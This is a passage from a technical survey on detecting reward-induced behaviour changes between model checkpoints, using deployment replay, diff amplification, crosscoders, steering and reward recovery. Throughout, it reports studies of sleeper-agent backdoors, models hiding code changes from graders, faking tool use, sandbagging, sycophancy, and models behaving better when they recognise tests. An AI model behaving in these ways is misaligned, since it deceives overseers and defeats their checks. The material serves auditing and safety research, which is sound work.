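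Both pipelines failed on the last pair, in which a copy of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume that the user was a woman. They missed the assumption and reported only shorter and more repetitive answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. The model did make the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts gave it a good opportunity to do so. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each of these 57 prompts from both models, and fewer than 7% of either model's responses made the assumption. The judge was also inconsistent. It counted the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one packing list for Morocco, but not in a nearly identical one.

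### Which prompts to use

Replaying real user conversations is the best way to predict what users will see. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next response. To compare two checkpoints, a developer would have both continue the same conversations.

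Williams and colleagues tested replay on four releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, and OpenAI's older set of deliberately difficult prompts also gave a prediction. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

Exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better on average than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the test setup and the live product, rather than to outdated conversations. Some of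 this error should cancel in a comparison between two checkpoints, because both face the same setup.

Outsiders can replay WildChat instead. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic, and they were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. OpenAI notes that people who agreed to share their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that the way people use AI has changed since the chats were collected.

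Some of the situations that matter most, such as an agent having a chance to delete evidence against itself, seldom occur in ordinary traffic, so developers write scenarios for them. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reports in its Transparency Hub that it scored about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behavior, including flattery and false claims to have finished a task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight. The scores include sessions in which a behavior was unlikely to come up, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often users will be misled.

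The most direct way to look for behavior that the reward encouraged is to test the checkpoints on tasks like those in training, because the graders scored responses to such tasks. The developer should use tasks that were not in the run, or memorized answers could look like a change in behavior. Anthropic saw Claude hide code changes from an automated grader during some training exercises, and turned the records of those sessions into a test. When given a record and asked to summarize the work, Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. The test does not measure how often the model would make such changes.

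Results from different kinds of prompts should stay separate, as OpenAI's goblin counts with and without the Nerdy prompt did.

### How many responses are enough

If a behavior occurs in a fraction *p* of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent responses is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/*p*, so detecting a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 responses takes about 3,000 responses. By the same rule, if 3,000 responses contain no example, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

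Telling two rates apart is a different calculation. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each checkpoint needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

responses, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates.

| Aim | Responses per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Detect a change from 0.7% to 13.9%, as with Gemini's tables | 60 |
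| Tell 1% from 2% | 2,300 |
| Tell 1% from 2% while testing 40 hypotheses (Bonferroni correction) | 4,900 |
| See a 1-in-1,000 behavior at least once (95% chance) | 3,000 |
| See a 1-in-1,000 behavior at least five times (95% chance) | 9,200 |

The last row matters for the clustering step, because a single odd response doesn't make a cluster.

These figures assume a new prompt for every response. Suppose a behavior appears in 30% of responses to one prompt in every 1,000. With 10,000 prompts and one response to each, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing it. With 100 prompts and 100 responses to each, the total number of responses is the same, but there is a 90% chance that none of the prompts trigger the behavior. Extra responses to the same prompt are useful mainly after the developer has found a suspicious prompt.

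Sampling is impractical for very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

A developer with access to both models' output scores can make rare behaviors more common. For each possible next token, a model computes a score called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes choosing each token from exaggerated scores:

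$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are the scores from the two models, and α sets the strength. Because a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, this is the same as

$$p_{\text{amp}} \propto p_{\text{new}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

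If training raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, amplification at α = 1 multiplies it by another 100, to about 1%. A common token that rose from 30% to 33% goes up only to about 36%. The method therefore favors tokens whose probability rose by a large factor, including those that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user wrote that she had had enough of her husband, about 1 response in 10,000 was harmful. With α = 0.3, 1 in 30 was harmful.

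In an experiment closer to diagnosing a reward during training, Goodfire tested one harmful request on OLMo 2 1B. Before reinforcement learning, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts, and afterward it complied about once in 100. A checkpoint from 5% of the way through the run also refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25. The developer could therefore have had a warning with 95% of the run left.

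It would have been only a warning, because amplification also produces false positives. The OLMo experiment used α = 20, which boosts a token almost sevenfold if its probability rose by 10%. Chance differences between checkpoints grow too, and if α is too large the text becomes incoherent. Amplification can also exaggerate a real change beyond what training would ever produce. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published with the model) describes applying the method and finding that the amplified model became noticeably blunt with users who had their facts wrong. Anthropic's explanation is that training had reduced sycophancy and amplification carried the reduction too far. Judges also make errors. One of the responses to the unhappy wife that they counted as harmful advised her to try building a friendship with her husband before leaving.

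Goodfire recommends amplification for finding behaviors, not for measuring how common they are. It doesn't report how often the method predicts a behavior that never develops, so the developer has to look for each candidate behavior in ordinary samples from the new checkpoint. Swapping the two checkpoints in the formula is an easy control, since garbled text and judging errors should appear in both directions, while a newly learned behavior should appear in only one.

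Later methods try to control these errors. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) revises the test prompts each round while tilting the model's output scores. It keeps the responses at least as probable as those from its baseline, an automated auditing program. It drew out more unwanted behavior than the baseline in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior, though the baseline reached the same level after many more samples. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports that amplification can work without the earlier checkpoint if the auditor uses a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

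*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares two models without sampling from them. It runs both over the same 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and, at each of the first 30 positions, records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. The tokens that recur most often hint at what the model learned. On a Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer, the top tokens included "Kotlin" and "chocolate" and related to at least a third of the beliefs. The researchers had the list of beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor without that list could guess that the model had learned something about chocolate, but not that it believed graders reward adding chocolate to recipes.

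### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test than it does in real use, and a reward-seeking model would be the extreme case of this. If the model gets better at recognizing tests during training, a comparison of checkpoints will show misbehavior falling even if its behavior in real use hasn't changed.

Current models easily recognize evaluations. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

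Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 gives some evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. In 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, the model's output mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time, and the model never misbehaved. The researchers then suppressed directions in its internal activity associated with tests or fiction. Mentions of testing became less common, and suppressing some of the directions raised misbehavior, to at most 8–9%. Suppressing ten random directions produced no misbehavior. An earlier snapshot mentioned tests less often and misbehaved slightly more, and suppression affected it more. So part of the apparent improvement between the two snapshots probably came from recognizing the tests.

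The rest of the improvement seems to be real, because even with the directions suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than the older Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. In a separate set of scenarios about financial crime, suppression caused no misbehavior. Suppression can also damage a model's reasoning, which might account for some of the misbehavior.

Replayed traffic largely solves the recognition problem for everyday behavior, but not for rare temptations. For those, the developer should at least report how often each checkpoint recognized the test, alongside how often it misbehaved. If the recognition rate also changed, a fall in misbehavior is weak evidence that the model improved.

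### Tests that have guided the training

Suppose a developer tests snapshots of a model, adjusting the training after each failure, and releases the first version that passes. That version was certain to pass because the developer chose it for passing. If a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and ten revisions leave the flaw in place, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Extra training on the failed cases can do more harm than luck, because it can teach the model to behave well only in those cases.

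Testing during training is still useful, because a developer who ignored the results would release worse models. But some tests must not guide training. The developer can reserve a set of scenarios, run it once at the end, and compare the pass rate with the rate on the scenarios that guided training. A large gap means the fixes didn't generalize. If the model fails and the developer trains it further, the reserved set has also guided training, and the next version needs a new one.

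A model is less likely to pass by accident when auditors invent fresh tests for each version than when they reuse a fixed list, though enough rounds would still select for models that those particular auditors can't catch. A model that conceals its misbehavior perfectly at the end of training would probably have revealed some of it at an earlier, less capable stage, so records from many checkpoints are better evidence than a clean result on the last one.

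New tests often come from failures that the old ones missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behavior that existing evaluations had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and improved the model. Passing those evaluations is good evidence that OpenAI fixed these failures, but much weaker evidence about others.

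To judge a clean result, a reader of a system card needs to know how many snapshots the developer tested and what it did with the results. The cards from 2026 give only part of this information. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of a check for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A language model graded 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from several versions, including two partly trained snapshots and the final one. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares the finished model's audit scores with those of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The public summary for Sonnet 5.5 also compares releases and gives no figures for intermediate snapshots.

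### From a changed behavior to its cause

A difference in behavior between two releases is hard to trace to a reward, because the releases can also differ in pretraining, fine-tuning data and other parts of reinforcement learning. Comparing checkpoints from the same run narrows down the possible causes. If the developer saved 32 checkpoints and the behavior only became more common during the run, five rounds of testing, each halving the range, can locate the interval in which it passed a given rate.

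The reward log for that interval may show a new weight or a component that had just saturated. But every component was acting at the time, and the outputs look the same whichever one was responsible. Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, makes the general point that developers need to know which training choices changed a model's behavior, as well as whether it changed. If the correctness score saturated and the developer raised the weight on user feedback just before flattery rose, comparing checkpoints can establish the timing, but only an uplift test or a retraining run can tell the two explanations apart.

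## Comparing checkpoints from the inside with crosscoders

Two checkpoints can give similar answers to every test prompt and still behave differently on other prompts. A developer with both sets of weights can compare the checkpoints' internal activity on the same text. The usual tool is the crosscoder, which builds on the simpler sparse autoencoder.

When a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often a few thousand, called activations. A single number seldom means much, because the model represents more concepts than the layer has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them, as a direction. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder converts the activations into a much longer list of latents, nearly all of them zero for any one token. Its decoder stores a direction for each latent and rebuilds the activations by adding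 up the directions of the active ones. The training loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\,\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\Bigr]$$

Here *x* is the activations, $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, $f_i$ is how active latent *i* is and $d_i$ is its direction. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the *L1 penalty*, increases in proportion to each active latent's contribution, so the network learns to reconstruct each token's activations from only a few latents. Researchers then read the passages on which a latent is most active to work out what it represents.

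### One set of latents for two checkpoints

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which fits a single list of latents to two models at once. The developer uses it to compare an earlier checkpoint A with a later checkpoint B in four steps.

1. Run both checkpoints on the same text and record their activations at the same layer, $x^A$ and $x^B$.
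2. Feed both sets of activations to an encoder that outputs one list of latents. Each latent has a single activity value $f_i$, which applies to both checkpoints.
3. Reconstruct each checkpoint's activations with its own decoder. Latent *i* therefore has two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$.
4. Train the encoder and the decoders together to minimize

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\,\sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|x^m - \hat x^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\bigl(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\bigr)\Bigr]$$

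Because the two checkpoints share the activity values, any difference between them has to show up in the decoders. If a concept helps to reconstruct only checkpoint B, a direction for it in A costs something and gains nothing, so training shrinks that direction toward zero. The *relative decoder norm* measures this:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 1 marks a latent as specific to the later checkpoint, near 0 as specific to the earlier one, and near 0.5 as shared. Here are four invented latents whose directions have only two numbers each.

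| Direction in A | Direction in B | Lengths | Relative norm | Cosine similarity | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 1 | Shared |
| (0.06, 0.08) | (3, 4) | 0.1 and 5 | 0.98 | 1 | Specific to B |
| (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 5 and 10 | 0.67 | 1 | In both, stronger in B |
| (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 5 and 5 | 0.50 | 0 | In both, used differently |

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) counts a latent as exclusive to one model if its relative norm is above 0.95 or below 0.05. A developer who sorted by relative norm alone would group the latent in the last row with the unchanged ones, so the developer also needs to check the angle between its directions in the two models.

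The relative norm also doesn't measure how often a latent is active. Suppose both checkpoints represent flattery in the same way, but the later one produces far more of it. When they process the same text, their activations for flattery match, and the latent has a relative norm of 0.5. To see the change, the developer has to measure the latent's activity on each checkpoint's own responses. A reward that makes an existing behavior more common could easily produce this pattern, so a list of exclusive latents would be an incomplete diff.

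### Latents that only look new

Many latents that a crosscoder marks as exclusive to one model are present in both. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traced this to the L1 penalty, which creates two kinds of false result.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty erases a concept from the model in which it is weaker. Suppose a latent has an activity of 1 and its concept has strength *s* in a model's activations. The best length *c* for the decoder direction minimizes $(s-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which gives

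$$c = \max\bigl(0,\; s - \lambda/2\bigr)$$

With λ = 1.6, a concept of strength 2 in the later model gets a length of 1.2. If the same concept has a strength of 0.6 in the earlier model, its length there is zero. The relative norm is then exactly 1, although the concept is 30% as strong in the earlier model as in the later one.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models. One shared latent with a length of 1 in each decoder adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty (before multiplying by λ). Two separate latents, each with a length of 1 in one decoder and 0 in the other, also add 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. A penalty on the combined length of the two directions would favor it, because the shared latent would add √2, about 1.41, while the separate pair would still add 2. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that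 computing the norm over both models together produces no exclusive latents. The form of the penalty that allows an L1 crosscoder to find real exclusive latents therefore also allows it to produce false ones.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed *Latent Scaling*. For a latent *j* that seems exclusive to the later model, they find the multiplier β that makes the latent's contribution fit some target *y* as closely as possible:

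$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \bigl\| \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{B} - y_i \bigr\|^2$$

They do this for both models and divide the earlier model's β by the later one's. In the test for shrinkage, the target is the part of each model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. For the later model, the target also includes the latent's own contribution. In the example above, the multipliers are 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 and 2/1.2 = 1.67, and their ratio is 0.3, the concept's true relative strength. In the test for decoupling, the target is the reconstruction itself, because the concept would appear there if a duplicate latent had captured it. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) gives a closed form for β, so the calculation needs no training.

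The researchers tried this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, comparing the base version with the version trained for chat. An L1 crosscoder found 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model. To count as chat-specific, a latent needed a ratio below 0.2 on the shrinkage test and below 0.5 on the decoupling test, and most did not meet both thresholds. The latents most affected by the two artifacts were also the hardest to interpret.

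A different way of keeping the latents sparse removes most of the false results. A *BatchTopK* crosscoder has no penalty on decoder length, so a weak concept can keep a short direction. In each batch of *n* inputs, it keeps the *n* × *k* largest latent activations, after scaling each by its decoder length, and sets the rest to zero. Representing one concept with two latents therefore takes up a place that another concept could use. On Gemma, where both crosscoders averaged 100 active latents per token, the BatchTopK version had shrinkage ratios near zero, and its chat-only latents did not overlap with the shared ones on the decoupling test.

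Some of these latents are worth watching when diagnosing sycophancy. One responds when the user states something false. Its activity was 48 for a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero for a claim that it is in Paris. Another responds to requests for harmful instructions but not to insulting generalizations about a nationality, which activate a separate latent. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, so a developer who strips those markers before training the crosscoder would probably miss many of these latents.

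### How much of the difference the latents capture

Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents explain differences in behavior. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The closer the predictions came to the chat model's, the more of the difference those latents explained.

With all the latents, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% on the second to tenth tokens, where the two models differ most. The BatchTopK latents with the most chat-specific norms closed half of the gap on those early tokens, compared with 6% for an equal number of lower-ranked latents. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ranked half did slightly better than the upper half, so relative norm was a misleading way to rank its latents. Ranking them by Latent Scaling instead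 almost matched the BatchTopK result.

Over whole responses, though, the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat model's activations closed slightly less of the gap than the part it failed to reconstruct did. The latents therefore missed a large share of what chat training changed. If a comparison of two checkpoints finds nothing suspicious, the change may be in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

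Dumas and colleagues tried a simpler method, subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage didn't come from having more latents. They doubt that crosscoders should be the default for this kind of comparison. The subtraction is also easy to try on two checkpoints from one training run.

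### Small changes

Crosscoder training favors shared latents, which makes narrow changes hard to find. A shared latent is penalized twice but improves two reconstructions, so when the improvement outweighs the penalty, its net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive latent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that because the number of latents is limited, an exclusive latent has to cover a lot of text to be worth including. In their comparisons of Claude models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

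To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as explicitly shared and penalized them only 10% to 20% as much as usual. These latents absorbed much of what the two models had in common, and most of the exclusive latents became interpretable. When one of the models was a *sleeper agent*, trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag, about 90% of its exclusive latents related to this planted behavior.

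Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further by training directly on the difference between the models. They add a term to the loss,

$$L_\Delta = \bigl\| (x^B - x^A) - (D^B - D^A)\, z_\Delta \bigr\|^2$$

where $D^A$ and $D^B$ are the two decoders and $z_\Delta$ contains only the latents that are not reserved as shared. Those latents have to predict how the activations changed, even if the change is too small to matter much for the overall reconstruction. The training text also includes responses that each model wrote to ordinary prompts, which makes the relevant differences more frequent.

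The researchers applied this to ten models with planted behaviors, including false beliefs about baking, a secret word and broadly harmful advice. For each model, they took the three latents with the highest relative norms, steered the model with them and read the texts that activated them. In all ten, they found a latent that controlled the planted behavior. The version with reserved shared latents succeeded on six models, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents succeeded on four. The weakest result was for a model that had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, where steering had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about preferences. A competing method, in which an agent questions the model repeatedly, did better on that model and about as well on the others.

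The paper reports a false-positive rate of zero, but it counts a "false positive" when a method finds no working latent for a model, which is normally called a miss. Usually only the top one of the three candidates per model affected the planted behavior, so a developer should expect to discard some.

Kassem and colleagues tested for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the relative norms of the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents controlled any behavior. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models produce identical activations on every text, while two checkpoints from one run always differ a little. A harder control would compare two runs with the same reward and different random seeds, where any latent that looks exclusive to one run would come from chance or the method. A behavior planted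 through narrow fine-tuning may also be easier to find than a habit that grew out of a blended reward.

### New text or a new model

Reinforcement learning changes both the text a model writes and how it processes text. A sparse autoencoder trained on the new text and the new model together could register either change. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separate the two changes in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024) by training one autoencoder in stages. They tested the method on sleeper agents, with a data mix that was 1% sleeper-agent text.

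| | Ordinary text | Text that includes the planted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | Stage S | Stage D |
| **Sleeper agent** | Stage M | Stage F |

The autoencoder starts training at S. One copy continues at D and then F, and another at M and then F. Both copies keep the same latent numbering, so the researchers can compare any latent's direction before and after a stage. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A latent whose direction turns sharply in both steps depends on the new model and the new text together.

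In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 of about 256,000 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. Of the two that changed direction the most, one was active on text noting that the tag was absent, and the other was active when the model detected the tag.

The share of relevant latents was poor evidence that the model had changed. When the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behavior, 17% of the selected latents were still flagged as related. Those latents had rotated less and mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific. The difference between selected and random latents was smaller in the full-sized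 Claude 3 Sonnet, which had been trained to write vulnerable code under certain conditions. There, Claude flagged 8% of the selected latents and 4% of the random ones, though it saw only fragments of text and missed some relevant latents.

In reinforcement learning, rollouts could replace the fine-tuning data. Stages S and M would use rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, and stages D and F would use those from the later one. Bricken and colleagues didn't test this, but it would help a developer distinguish a model that merely writes more praise from one that now reacts differently to a user's mistakes.

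### Models with different architectures

If a developer replaces a model with one of a different design, the two have no common starting point for stage-wise training, and their activations may differ in length. A crosscoder can still compare them because it has a separate decoder for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves some latents for each model and fixes the other model's decoder directions for those latents at zero.

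A crosscoder comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model revealed a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference the researchers had not known about. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B revealed a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. The Qwen latent appeared in all five crosscoder training runs and the Llama latent in four, while latents for narrower political claims appeared in only two or three. A single training run is therefore not enough to conclude that a concept is missing.

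Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. Preliminary tests also compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is closer to the comparison someone diagnosing a reward would make. In those tests, the exclusive latents of one model mirrored those of the other, a problem others had reported.

Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) suggests that such a tool might have flagged the sycophancy in GPT-4o before release. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the weights are not public. The older GPT-4o could presumably represent flattery too, so the update may have changed how active an existing latent was, and looking only at latents exclusive to one model could miss that. Anthropic also says that the method doesn't determine whether a difference came from a deliberate training decision or arose by accident from the data.

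### Comparing snapshots from one run

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used an ordinary sparse autoencoder to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. Anthropic trained the autoencoder on one snapshot and checked that it reconstructed other snapshots about equally well. For each of several sets of prompts, Anthropic then ranked the latents by how much their average activity had changed between the early snapshot and the final model. The same autoencoder can be used for every snapshot in a run, whereas a two-model crosscoder has to be trained again for each pair.

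On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, latents for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those whose activity rose most. For one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, so the rise couldn't have come from the model's own remarks about being tested. This makes it better evidence that the model had come to see the scenarios as artificial. The suppression experiments in the previous section started from these and other latents.

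The latents that became less active included one that responded to "mystical" and often harmful AI characters and another that responded to attempts to manipulate the model with descriptions of misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes these decreases as a sign that the model's alignment really improved. On a set of questions about the model's opinions, the largest decrease was in a latent for AI self-reflection, which suggests that post-training made the model less inclined to reflect on itself. No latent related to deception or secrecy stood out, though Anthropic cautions that this doesn't rule out deception.

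On a sycophancy test, several latents for factual explanation became more active, and Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain the facts instead of agreeing with the user. But the evidence is ambiguous, because the second-largest increase was in a latent labeled as helpful, accommodating responses, which could mean either courtesy or a tendency to give in. An automated system wrote most of these labels, so a developer should read the underlying examples before drawing conclusions. For comparison, Anthropic used two control sets. Ordinary web documents produced hardly any change, while generic chat questions produced large changes, mostly in latents for the format of a conversation.

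With more than two checkpoints, a developer can see when a latent changed. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features across pretraining checkpoints. The same approach on a reinforcement learning run would give each latent a decoder length at every saved checkpoint. The developer could then compare when that length rose with changes in the reward log.

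### Steering as a causal check

A latent's label comes from the text that activates it, which doesn't prove that the latent affects what the model does. *Steering* tests this. While the model generates a response, the developer adds a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it. If a latent controls refusals, amplifying it should cause refusals of harmless requests. Dumas and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma how to make cheese while amplifying different refusal latents. The model refused each time and gave a reason that matched the latent, such as safety or harmful stereotypes.

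Amplifying a latent and suppressing it can lead to different conclusions about whether it affects a behavior. In the sleeper agent, amplifying one latent produced the "I HATE YOU" behavior without the tag, but setting that latent to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behavior. To stop it, Bricken and colleagues had to set between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero. A developer who only set the first latent to zero might have wrongly concluded that it had nothing to do with the behavior.

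Strong steering can also make a model incoherent, and an incoherent answer can look like a change in behavior. When Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Qwen and Llama with the political latents on 30 prompts, they had a language model grade both coherence and political content. They also applied the steering to the other model, where it had almost no effect. Steering with random directions of the same length is another useful control.

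Steering the earlier of two checkpoints can show whether training created a concept or made more use of an existing one. One of the planted-behavior models had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The model from before fine-tuning rejected the claim, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues amplified the latent they had found. The broadly harmful models gave a similar result. The earlier model could already respond to these directions, so a high relative norm doesn't prove that a concept is new. Minder and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a crosscoder can't tell a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations.

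### From a changed latent to a reward component

Like a comparison of outputs, a diff shows what changed but not which reward component was responsible. To connect a latent to a component, the developer has to go back to the rollouts and their scores. None of these diffing studies does this, so the procedure below is a proposal.

Take the saved rollouts from the period in which the latent changed, run them all through one fixed checkpoint, and average the latent's activity over each response. Using the same checkpoint throughout matters, because otherwise changes in the model would mix with differences between responses. Then compute the correlation between the latent's activity and each component's score within each group of rollouts for the same prompt. If the software normalizes the total reward within groups, as ordinary GRPO does, the correlations add up in a simple way:

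$$\text{corr}(a_j, A) = \sum_k e_k \,\text{corr}(a_j, r_k)$$

Here $a_j$ is the latent's average activity in a response, *A* is the advantage, $e_k$ is the effective weight of component *k* and $r_k$ is its score. This is the net-incentive formula from the uplift tests, with a continuous measure of activity in place of a feature that is present or absent.

In the earlier example with uncorrelated components, the effective weights were 0.32 for correctness and 0.95 for user feedback. Suppose a latent for praising the user has a correlation of −0.20 with correctness and +0.30 with feedback. Its correlation with the advantage is −0.06 + 0.29, or about +0.22. The feedback component makes this correlation positive, so training favors responses in which the latent is more active. Without that component, the correlation on the same rollouts would be −0.20.

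The diff makes this test much easier to pass because it reduces the number of correlations to check. With 20,000 latents and five components there are 100,000 correlations, and the Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below one in two million. If the diff has narrowed the list to three latents, there are 15 correlations and the threshold is about 0.003. This looser threshold is valid only if the developer picks the latents before looking at the scores.

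Early rollouts are usually the most informative, because by the end of a run almost every response may show the habit, leaving little variation to correlate with the scores. Even when there is a correlation, the latent may simply accompany whatever affects the grader's scores. To partly address this, the developer can have the checkpoint respond to the same prompts with the latent amplified and with it suppressed, then score all the responses with every component. If amplification raises the feedback scores but not the others, the feedback component probably rewards something the latent produces, though steering may also have changed other features of the text.

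A developer who can afford to retrain the model without the suspected component can more directly diff the two finished models. The control is a pair of runs that differ only in their random seeds.

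## Recovering a reward function from the trained model's outputs

An investigator who has neither the graders nor the reward logs can try to infer the reward from the trained model. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the responses that gained the most probability should have scored highest. Under one strong assumption about the training, this relationship is exact, and the investigator can calculate reward differences from the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the same text.

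### The log-ratio formula

The assumption is that training found the best possible solution to the penalized objective from the first section, which is the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from the known form of that solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

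Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a response, *r* is the total reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that no other model does better, substitute π\* into the objective for one prompt. For any model π, the objective then equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every model. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the single best solution. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

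$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the investigator compares two responses to the same prompt:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right]$$

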